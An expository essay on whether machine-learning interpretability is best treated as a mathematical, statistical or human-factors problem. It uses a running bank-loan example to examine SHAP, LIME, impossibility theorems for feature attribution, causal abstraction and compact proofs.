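# Whether interpretability of machine learning models is a mathematical, statistical or human-factors problem

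## The question, and the three answers to it

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to make a model's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people. A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. One model might take a patient's records and return a risk of death, while another might label a hotel review "positive" or "negative". People can read some models directly, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. These are commonly called glass boxes, the term used in Sankaran's *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2024). A large neural network is a black box, and explaining why it produced a particular output requires some further technique. Many writers use "explainability" or "intelligibility" to mean much the same thing as interpretability, and they have not agreed on how the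 terms differ.

In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a medical case that shows why people want interpretable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model was a list of readable rules, including one that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Asthma is a serious risk factor, but hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where most did well, and the data recorded the outcomes without the care that led to them. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rules, and they might well have missed it in a black-box model.

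### What the methods take in and give out

A feature attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each part of that input (each "feature") a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME, a widely used method, fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near that input, and reports the weights. SHAP, the main alternative, uses the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, it reveals the features in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes when each one is revealed, and averages those changes for each feature.

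As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some property of the input from these activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. The probe makes a guess for each input, and the researcher measures its accuracy. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

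A sparse autoencoder also starts from activations, but researchers don't specify in advance what it should find. It is a second network, trained to represent each list of activations using a few active features from a very large set, and to rebuild the original list from those few. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given feature and try to name it, hoping that each feature has one meaning.

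A circuit is a claim about how a network produces a particular behaviour, such as getting simple sums right. The researcher switches off or overwrites parts of the network to see which changes disturb the behaviour, then draws a diagram of the components that supposedly carry it out.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, based on inputs such as income, existing debt, the number of late payments and the age of their accounts. One applicant gets a low score and the bank turns her down. A feature attribution method assigns a number to each input, and the number for income is the largest, so the loan officer tells her that income mattered most. Is that a good explanation?

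An obvious answer is that an explanation is good if it accurately reflects what the model does, a property called faithfulness. Sankaran compares this to density in charts, because a faithful explanation shows more of the model just as a dense chart shows more of the data. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually remove or scramble a supposedly important feature and see how much worse the predictions become. If scrambling income worsens them more than scrambling any other feature, the explanation "income mattered most" passes the test.

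An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, which can be adapted to the bank. Suppose that people borrow roughly in proportion to their income, and that only borrowing beyond the usual level for that income predicts default. High earners then default as often as low earners, so income alone doesn't predict default. The model still needs income to calculate how far an applicant's debt exceeds the usual debt for someone on that salary. Scrambling income therefore lowers accuracy, and an explanation that cites income counts as faithful. But a loan officer who took it to mean that low earners are bad risks would be wrong. Variables that improve a prediction without being predictive themselves are called suppressors, and Haufe and colleagues think they are common in real data.

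An explanation can also be faithful but too coarse to be useful, which is why Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call faithfulness necessary in most cases but never sufficient. What else an explanation needs depends on what people want from it.

### One word for several goals

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims were only quasi-scientific. After reviewing the literature, he concluded the latter. In his account, people ask for an interpretation when the score a model was trained to maximise leaves out something they care about, and what it leaves out varies from case to case.

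Trust is the goal that papers mention most readily, but it can mean different things. If it only means confidence that the model predicts well, good accuracy is enough and no explanation is needed. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Other researchers want clues about causes in the world, or want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example of changing conditions is credit scoring. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used a simple statistical model and cited interpretability as a reason. But a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, which leaves her no better able to repay. The remaining goals are usefulness to a human decision-maker and fairness, which for Lipton includes a real chance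 to contest the decision.

The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as varied. Lipton separates transparency, or knowing how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers anything else one can learn from the model after training. Transparency can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has a plain meaning, or that the training procedure has known guarantees. Lipton calls the first of these simulatability, though later writers often use the word more loosely for how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing an explanation. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the training of a weighted sum over thousands of engineered inputs is well understood, but the sum is impractical to work through by hand, even compared with a compact neural network. The meaning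 of a weight also depends on the other inputs, so the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency.

Lipton asked only that anyone who claims interpretability define it, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. He also warned that explanations tuned to satisfy people may be plausible but false, as when a college attributes its admissions decisions to "leadership" to conceal racial discrimination. Ten years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list unclear problem formulations among the field's basic faults, so the field evidently hasn't met his demand.

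### What would settle it

Three groups of researchers have taken up that demand, and they disagree about what would satisfy it.

The mathematical view is that an explanation cannot be checked until someone has defined what it should show. Haufe and colleagues argue that most attribution methods began as algorithms, without such a definition. LIME was introduced without defining which features would be the right ones to highlight, so its output became the definition of importance and could not count as a mistake. The statement "Income mattered most" has the same problem. LIME's weight for income and SHAP's average for income are different quantities, the two methods may well rank the inputs differently, and without a definition nobody can say which is wrong. The bank needs a definition of what the number stands for and a proof that the method delivers it under stated assumptions. Haufe and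 colleagues propose, as one requirement, that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, here repayment. Income in the debt example has no such association, so a method that highlights it fails. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes a branch of research, under way since about 2018, that goes further and requires definitions in formal logic, exact computation and certified results. A proof has the advantage of covering every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has tested.

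A statistician would object that a well-defined number can still be noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper argues that every explanation is an inference from finite evidence and needs the usual safeguards: a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with a system that lacks the structure in question, and some assurance that the evidence singles out one explanation among the many that might fit.

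The bank could make two practical checks. It could train the model on a different sample of past customers and see whether income still comes first. It could also run the same attribution method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about credit. The method might return income there too, perhaps only because incomes are the largest numbers in the file. If so, the explanation reflects the method and the data, and doesn't tell the applicant why the trained model scored her as it did. The paper reports that attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits have all produced plausible-looking explanations of random networks. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) reaches a similar position by a different argument. It treats an explanation as a summary statistic of a function, and someone must then establish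 separately whether that statistic is faithful and useful.

The human-factors view starts from the applicant and the loan officer. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that understanding always belongs to particular people, so a researcher who claims to have provided it must say who those people are and what they are trying to do, propose a falsifiable hypothesis, and test it on them. The refused applicant may want to know what she would have to change to get the loan, which is less useful to a data scientist debugging the same model. They note that American credit law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, so these explanations do have readers. The test of "income mattered most" is then whether the officer who sees it catches more of the model's errors, or whether the applicant can act on it or dispute it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure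 an explanation's value by how much it improves a specified decision. Someone who holds this view can grant that a score is well defined and stable across samples and still say that it explains nothing if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation

The most common vocabulary for sorting the evidence comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and they criticize researchers for mostly judging it by "you'll know it when you see it". They propose instead to sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

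Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or part of it. The bank would have its own loan officers decide actual applications with and without the model's explanations, and ideally would compare those explanations with ones written by a colleague. This is expensive, but it directly tests what the bank cares about. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part. The experimenter might ask them which of two explanations is better, what the model's output will be given an explanation, or what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation.

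Doshi-Velez and Kim say the evaluation should match the claim, and they do not rank these kinds of evaluation from good to bad. A paper about a better way to optimise sparse models can report sparsity, while a paper that promises to help loan officers needs experiments with people. They add, though, that a formal stand-in is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, and that results at each level should inform the others. For instance, they suggest building a large table that records how well each method worked on each real task, which could show what kinds of task call for what kinds of explanation. They concede that every cell would be costly to fill in.

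The scheme fits the three views only loosely. Proofs and faithfulness tests both fall under "no people", and the statistical view has no category of its own, because any of these evaluations can be run with or without error bars and a comparison with chance. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formulated the problem (a bank may want a "fair" model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires). They distinguish this from uncertainty, which ordinary methods can quantify. That seems right about the model's predictions, but it leaves open how uncertain the explanation is.

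### What they actually disagree about

A researcher can hold all three views, and several of the most committed advocates come close. Haufe and colleagues propose a development process that begins with interviews and questionnaires to find out what users need to know. It then moves to formal requirements, a method, theoretical analysis and tests on artificial data where the right answer is known, and ends with robustness and similar refinements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges explanations by whether they help people predict and control a system, which is a practical standard stated in statistical terms.

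Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose a mathematical definition of interpretability that depends on the user. A model meets their first condition if, for every possible input, a user who is given the input in terms she understands would predict the same result as the model, once its output is translated into those terms too. Checking every input is infeasible even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, of which there are about 10^30. Their further conditions therefore require a model to discard irrelevant information, to use concepts that mean the same to the user, and to have a form she can reason about. A model that answers "yes" when exactly one of two things is true may be interpretable to a researcher but not to a student who can only add up weighted factors. They offer the definition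 as a reply to a view they credit to Murphy (2023), that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. It is a partial reply at best, because the definition takes the user's way of thinking as given, and finding out how a user thinks requires experiments.

The three answers disagree about what comes first and which evidence can overrule which. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a formal measure is justified by studies with people. Haufe and colleagues argue that human judgement cannot be the only check on correctness, because an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, and may accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. Suppose the bank's explanation satisfies its definition and holds up when the model is retrained on new customers, but the loan officers who see it decide no better than those who do not. A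 mathematician can say that the explanation is correct and that the bank should train its staff. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach would say that the explanation has failed, at least for those officers and that task. A statistician would want to know how many officers took part before agreeing with either view.

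## What mathematical proofs establish about explanations

On the mathematical view, the bank must supply a definition and a proof, and the Shapley value is the best-known attempt to provide them. It is appealing partly because a uniqueness theorem seems to show that no other way of dividing up a prediction is defensible.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, a researcher treats the features as players. She also needs a value function v, which assigns to every set S of features the output she would expect from the model if she knew only the features in S. With d features in all, the attribution for feature j is

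φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected output when j joins the features in S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before j. The formula is therefore SHAP's average over orders, written out.

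Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

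Each axiom sounds fair, and only one way of dividing v among the features satisfies them all. A rival method must break at least one axiom, so its defenders have to say which they would give up. The axioms don't constrain how the researcher chose v, even though they appear to provide the validation that LIME lacked.

### Two correct answers for one applicant

A small credit model shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a bank records two yes-or-no entries for each customer. x1 is 1 if the customer's declared income is above some threshold, and x2 is 1 if the income reported by her employer is above it. The two entries always agree in the bank's data, and both are 1 for half the customers and 0 for the rest. The model returns x1 and ignores x2.

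For an applicant with 1 in both entries, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the applicant's attributions must add up to 0.5. To calculate v, the researcher has to decide how to fill in an entry treated as unknown. She can draw it at random from the data, independently of the known entry (the "interventional" value function), or infer it from the known entry (the "observational" value function).

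| Known entries | v with independent draws | v with inference from the known entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each attribution is an average over the two possible orders. With independent draws, revealing x1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or last, and revealing x2 adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0). With inference, whichever entry is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.25, 0.25).

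Both answers satisfy all four axioms. With independent draws, x2 never changes v, so it must get zero under the null-player axiom. With inference, the two entries are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares under the symmetry axiom. The axioms apply to a different v in each case and give the bank no reason to prefer one v over the other.

The bank can choose between the two answers based on what it wants to know. If it wants to know how altering one field in the file would change the score, (0.5, 0) is the better answer, because altering x2 does nothing. (0.25, 0.25) is reasonable if the bank wants to know which entries would let an outsider guess the score, because either entry reveals it completely. An auditor who read this second answer as a description of the program would wrongly conclude that the program depends on x2.

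Independent draws have a different weakness, because they require the model's output for files such as (1, 0), which no customer has. A second model that returned x2 instead of x1 would give every real customer the same score as the first, but its attributions would be (0, 0.5). A developer could produce any split of the 0.5 by choosing outputs between 0 and 1 for the two impossible files. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a more general result of this kind for data in which two features are always equal. They also note that practitioners mainly use independent draws, because these are much simpler to estimate.

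### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Even after the bank has chosen a value function, the applicant may misread the result. She will probably take a positive number for income to mean that more income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this inference is not justified in general.

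Their theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". A complete method's attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over some reference data, which is the efficiency axiom again. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

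The failure is easiest to see with one feature, such as income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output for this applicant minus the average output. Suppose two models both give her 0.5, but near her salary one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Changing the outputs for people on very different salaries can bring both models' averages to 0.3, so that both give income an attribution of +0.2. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each feature in an additive model reduces to the one-feature case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution.

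The consequence is a limit on hypothesis testing. A user sees the attribution and applies a rule to decide between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both figures are for the least favourable model. The theorem shows that specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, a total the user could also get by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

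The result assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which attributions describe correctly. It also does not apply to the raw gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own position) if the question is only about a sufficiently small change. For that question, the gradient provably succeeds where SHAP provably cannot, although it is a much cruder method.

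Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against assuming that training avoids the worst cases the theorem concerns. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true direction in between 25% and 50% of cases on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved individual features up and down to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at finding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the three image datasets. These results shift the burden of proof to anyone who uses attributions for these purposes, though they don't show that attributions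 fail for every trained network.

The paper mentions a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone can't establish it.

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that interpretability is hopeless. Somebody who has stated a concrete question can often answer it by running the model. To find out whether a score is sensitive to income, the bank can change income in the file and look at the new score. If the output cannot change faster than some rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change of size ε with probability at least

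1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L equal to 1, a change in income of up to 5% and a change in output of 1%, the term 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, so five trials give a detection rate of about 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, the paper's example needs roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The improvement comes from testing the model directly on a specific question, whereas an attribution reduces the model's behaviour to one number before anyone has specified what the number is for. The limit L on the rate of change doesn't explain the improvement, because the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods still holds for models that obey such a limit.

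### How much one explanation can reveal

Attribution methods have positive guarantees, but mostly for models people could already understand. Ulrike von Luxburg, a theorist at Tübingen, made this complaint in a 2023 workshop talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog. Von Luxburg presented an extension of Shapley values that also assigns numbers to combinations of up to n features. It recovers a model exactly if no interaction in the model involves more than n features. The result is readable if the model has few interactions. But a deep network may have interactions among very many features, and the exact explanation then has too many terms for anyone to read. Ordinary SHAP explanations stay short because they average over all the interactions.

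Günther, von Luxburg and colleagues turned the complaint into a conjecture that a function must already be simple if its decision on every input has a useful explanation. To prove a version of it, they had to define "useful". They could not rely on faithfulness, because an "explanation" that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, since it depends only on the model, but adds nothing.

Günther and colleagues define an informative explanation by how far it narrows down what the model could be. The bank's model might be any function in a given class, such as all decision trees of depth three. The applicant's score rules out the functions that would have scored her differently, and the explanation then rules out some of the rest. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions form a strictly less complex class than those left by the score alone.

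Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws n inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average, over many such draws, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) that any function g in the class achieves, where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. A class that can fit any labels has high complexity, and someone who knows only that a model belongs to it can predict little about the model.

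A gradient is highly informative about a linear function, because the slope and one output determine the whole function. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at the applicant's position rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can still fit random labels just as well. The paper's main results follow the same pattern.

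| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP with independent draws | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth, given enough sample points |
| Anchor: a rule under which most inputs get the same decision | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth, given enough sample points |
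| Perfect anchor: such a rule with no exceptions | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual: some input that gets the other decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth, given enough sample points |
| Strong counterfactual: the closest input that gets the other decision | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

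The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a large part of the input space. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep tree can fit random labels using regions small enough to avoid all those inputs, and can still adjust its average. Fixing the SHAP values therefore doesn't prevent the tree from fitting the labels. The same holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP describes each feature's contribution in such a model exactly.

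This last case also shows how demanding the definition is. SHAP correctly shows the applicant how much each feature contributed to her score, but the definition counts this as uninformative because it reveals nothing about other applicants. A weak counterfactual might show her that the bank would approve an otherwise identical file with £4,000 less debt. She can act on that, but under the definition it is uninformative about a rich class of models, because fixing the output at one point does not affect the ability to fit random labels elsewhere. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that explanations need only concern one decision. They answer that explanation algorithms examine the model at other inputs, and that one can hardly judge an algorithm on isolated explanations. This gives an auditor a good reason to care about their definition, but it is a weaker reason for an applicant.

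The definition is also purely qualitative. Any reduction in complexity counts, however slight, and "simple" covers a wide range. The authors point out that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so a class that satisfies their conditions may still contain useful networks. They leave to future work the question of how much a person would learn from the gradient of a network in that class.

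### Explanations that cover a whole region

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative even about very complex models, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. (The paper has also appeared under the more cautious title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) Both kinds of explanation describe a model's behaviour across a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor might be "every applicant with income above £40,000 and no late payments gets approved". A strong counterfactual identifies the closest file with the opposite decision, so every closer file gets the same decision as the applicant. Either explanation rules out all functions that behave differently anywhere in a region with positive probability.

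To show that a counterfactual is the closest one, someone has to rule out every closer file. Günther and colleagues observe that practical counterfactual tools stop once they find a file near the applicant's that gets a different decision, without guaranteeing that it is the closest. They suggest that developers could instead attach extra information to an ordinary explanation. For example, a gradient becomes informative about functions with limited slopes if the developer also certifies how quickly the gradient can change within some distance of the applicant's file.

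The research that *Logic-Based Explainability* describes starts from such guarantees. It often explains a prediction with a smallest sufficient set of features. The values of these features guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. In the two-entry credit model, {x1} is sufficient for the applicant because the output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. The set {x2} is not sufficient because the model would return 0 for the file (0, 1).

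That conclusion depends on counting files that never occur. If the researcher restricts the guarantee to files in which the entries agree, then x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, and {x2} is sufficient too. The same choice that separated (0.5, 0) from (0.25, 0.25) therefore also determines which sets of features are sufficient. A formal explanation makes the choice explicit, and a solver can then check the guarantee, but the solver can't determine which files the bank ought to consider. Checking also takes a lot of computation. With forty unspecified yes-or-no features there are about a trillion files to cover, so the solver must eliminate huge numbers of them at once, and there are few easy ways to do that for a large neural network.

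### Matching a network to an algorithm

Attributions and sufficient sets relate a model's inputs to its outputs. A circuit is a more ambitious explanation because it describes the intermediate steps. Causal abstraction is the leading mathematical account of when such a description is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes it as a foundation for research on how networks work internally.

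The method begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose the network receives four items and must output "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results. The researcher must specify which part of the network's activations represents each of these intermediate results. The function that connects the activations to the results is called an alignment map.

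She then tests the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a base input in which both pairs match, so the correct answer is "yes". She runs it again on a source input in which the left pair differs, and copies the activations that supposedly represent "left pair equal" from the second run into the first. With the same substitution, the algorithm has "no" for the left pair and "yes" for the right pair, so it returns "no". If the network also switches to "no", the hypothesis has passed one test. The share of such tests on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes as a graded measure of how well the abstraction holds. If they agree under every intervention, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network in the full sense.

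This is a stricter test than training a probe, because it requires the activations to affect the output in the right way. But the outcome depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows. Researchers first looked for each intermediate result in its own group of neurons. They later allowed maps that first rotate the activations, so a result could be spread across many neurons as a weighted sum. The definition of causal abstraction permits much more complicated maps, provided they are reversible.

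Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map is unrestricted, the test rules out almost no algorithms. Under their assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map gives perfect agreement under every intervention of the kind that researchers use in practice. A network could therefore count as implementing several incompatible algorithms at once.

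The proof relies mainly on two of the assumptions. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and some activations in each layer must be able to produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate results itself, and store them in the hypothesized locations. When the researcher swaps one of these results, the map can translate the altered combination back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can, that the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

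Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce such maps in practice by training maps of increasing complexity on small networks for the matching task. With rotations, accuracy for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the information was no longer there in usable form. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map still achieved over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the task and so fall outside the theorem.

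A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Only the two larger models tested learned to do this. With a complex enough map, the hypothesised algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly while their weights were still random. A researcher who looked only at this match would have concluded that a network was using the algorithm even though it could not complete the sentence.

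Restricting the maps to rotations avoids the theorem, but the restriction needs its own justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks provide clear examples. Sutter and colleagues interpret the wider evidence as showing that networks do encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a researcher who allows only rotations may miss real structure, although allowing any map risks finding structure that isn't there. Rotations don't remove that risk entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular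 or plural.

Tests on new data seem a more promising safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. A map that did transfer would be better evidence of a real mechanism. The choice of test set matters a great deal, though, because their maps generalised well to new sentences made from familiar names. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends other precautions, such as assigning separate parts of the system to each variable and intervening on several variables together, but it concedes that these reduce the problem without eliminating it.

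### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Causal abstraction has no agreed penalty for a complicated map. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a test for explanations that penalizes complexity. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and they measure how much computation the proof takes and how close the bound is to the actual accuracy.

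One test case is a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that must return the largest of K numbers. Running every possible input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but with four numbers between 0 and 63 it takes nearly 17 million runs. Somebody who understands how the network finds the maximum can group many inputs together and check only the worst case in each group. If the explanation is accurate, this gives a nearly exact bound with much less computation. If it leaves out something important, the proof must allow for the worst that the missing part could do, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

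*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure as a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. Because the bound has to follow from the actual weights, a mistaken explanation can lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee. An alignment map that did the algorithm's work would presumably gain little here, since the proof would have to account for everything the map did.

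Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of a proof's bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. They also found a serious obstacle, which they call structureless errors. The weights of a trained network never match a tidy explanation exactly, and the small deviations follow no pattern that a proof could exploit. Many of these deviations may cancel out in practice, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all worsen the result, and the assumed errors compound as the calculation proceeds.

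Gross and colleagues tested only single-layer, attention-only transformers on a toy task. For one part of the network, they could not shorten the proof much. The proofs also gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network, so the evidence so far is that proofs can evaluate an explanation researchers already have. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and still presents the method as a way to assess explanations that come from elsewhere. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. These estimates would be more practical, but they would not be proofs, and researchers would have to check how often they are wrong.

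### Where the assumptions come from

A proof about an explanation establishes a property under stated assumptions, which the bank must justify separately. In the two-entry credit model, the attributions (0.25, 0.25) follow from the assumption that declared and reported incomes always agree. This assumption is about customers, and a single applicant whose employer reports a different figure would refute it. Direct trials are reliable if there is a limit on how fast the model's score can change, and the bank must verify that limit or enforce it during training. Researchers also need experiments to determine whether language models represent concepts linearly.

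The choice of property also needs support from outside the mathematics. Günther and colleagues say that their analysis ignores the person who receives the explanation, and they present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) tried to include that person by defining a model as completely interpretable if each of its intermediate results closely matches a step in some human process for recognising the same input. Pan and Zhang acknowledge that nobody can write down these human processes, since there may be infinitely many and people are unaware of some of them. Their training procedure therefore shows a user what individual neurons respond to and keeps the neurons that the user considers meaningful.

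## The case for treating explanations as statistical estimates

Statisticians have long worked with numbers that are exactly defined but easy to misuse. A country's mean income can be calculated from its list of incomes by simple arithmetic, but the mean may be the wrong number for the question, and a survey of a thousand households may estimate it poorly. Explanations can have the same two problems, and a mathematical proof doesn't solve either one.

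### An explanation as a summary of a function

Bordt and colleagues take up the choice of number. A statistic of a distribution is any rule that takes a whole probability distribution and returns a few numbers, such as the mean or the median. They define a statistic of a function in the same way, as a rule

F(f, D, x) → k numbers

that takes a model f and may also use a distribution D of inputs and one particular input x. SHAP fits this definition. For the refused applicant, f is the bank's model, D is the population of customers that the method uses to fill in unknown entries, x is her file, and the k numbers are the attributions. LIME, gradients and the closest file with the opposite decision also fit. So do a model's error rate and the usual measures of its fairness, which people don't normally call explanations.

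If a regulator wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently, Bordt and colleagues would have her measure this directly. A SHAP value of zero for sex doesn't show that the model is fair. They allow that explanations may help her find out why a model is unfair once she knows that it is.

The definition also allows useless rules. "Return the score of the first customer in the file" is a statistic of a function, so separating useful summaries from useless ones requires another criterion.

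### When a summary has a meaning

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, because the idea has no formal statement to compare the formula with. But some arguments come close to a proof, and Bordt and colleagues describe two.

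In the 1930s, mathematicians tried to define what it means for a function to be computable. Alan Turing used an imaginary machine, Alonzo Church used a notation for functions, and a third definition used recursion. All three definitions turned out to cover the same functions, and this convergence is good evidence that they captured the intended idea.

A formalisation can also be justified by derivation, which means listing the properties that any formalisation ought to have and showing that only one candidate has them all. Cox used this method to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Shapley's uniqueness theorem has the same form, but it doesn't fully define importance because the researcher still has to choose the value function.

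LIME, SHAP and other feature attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all formalise the same concept.
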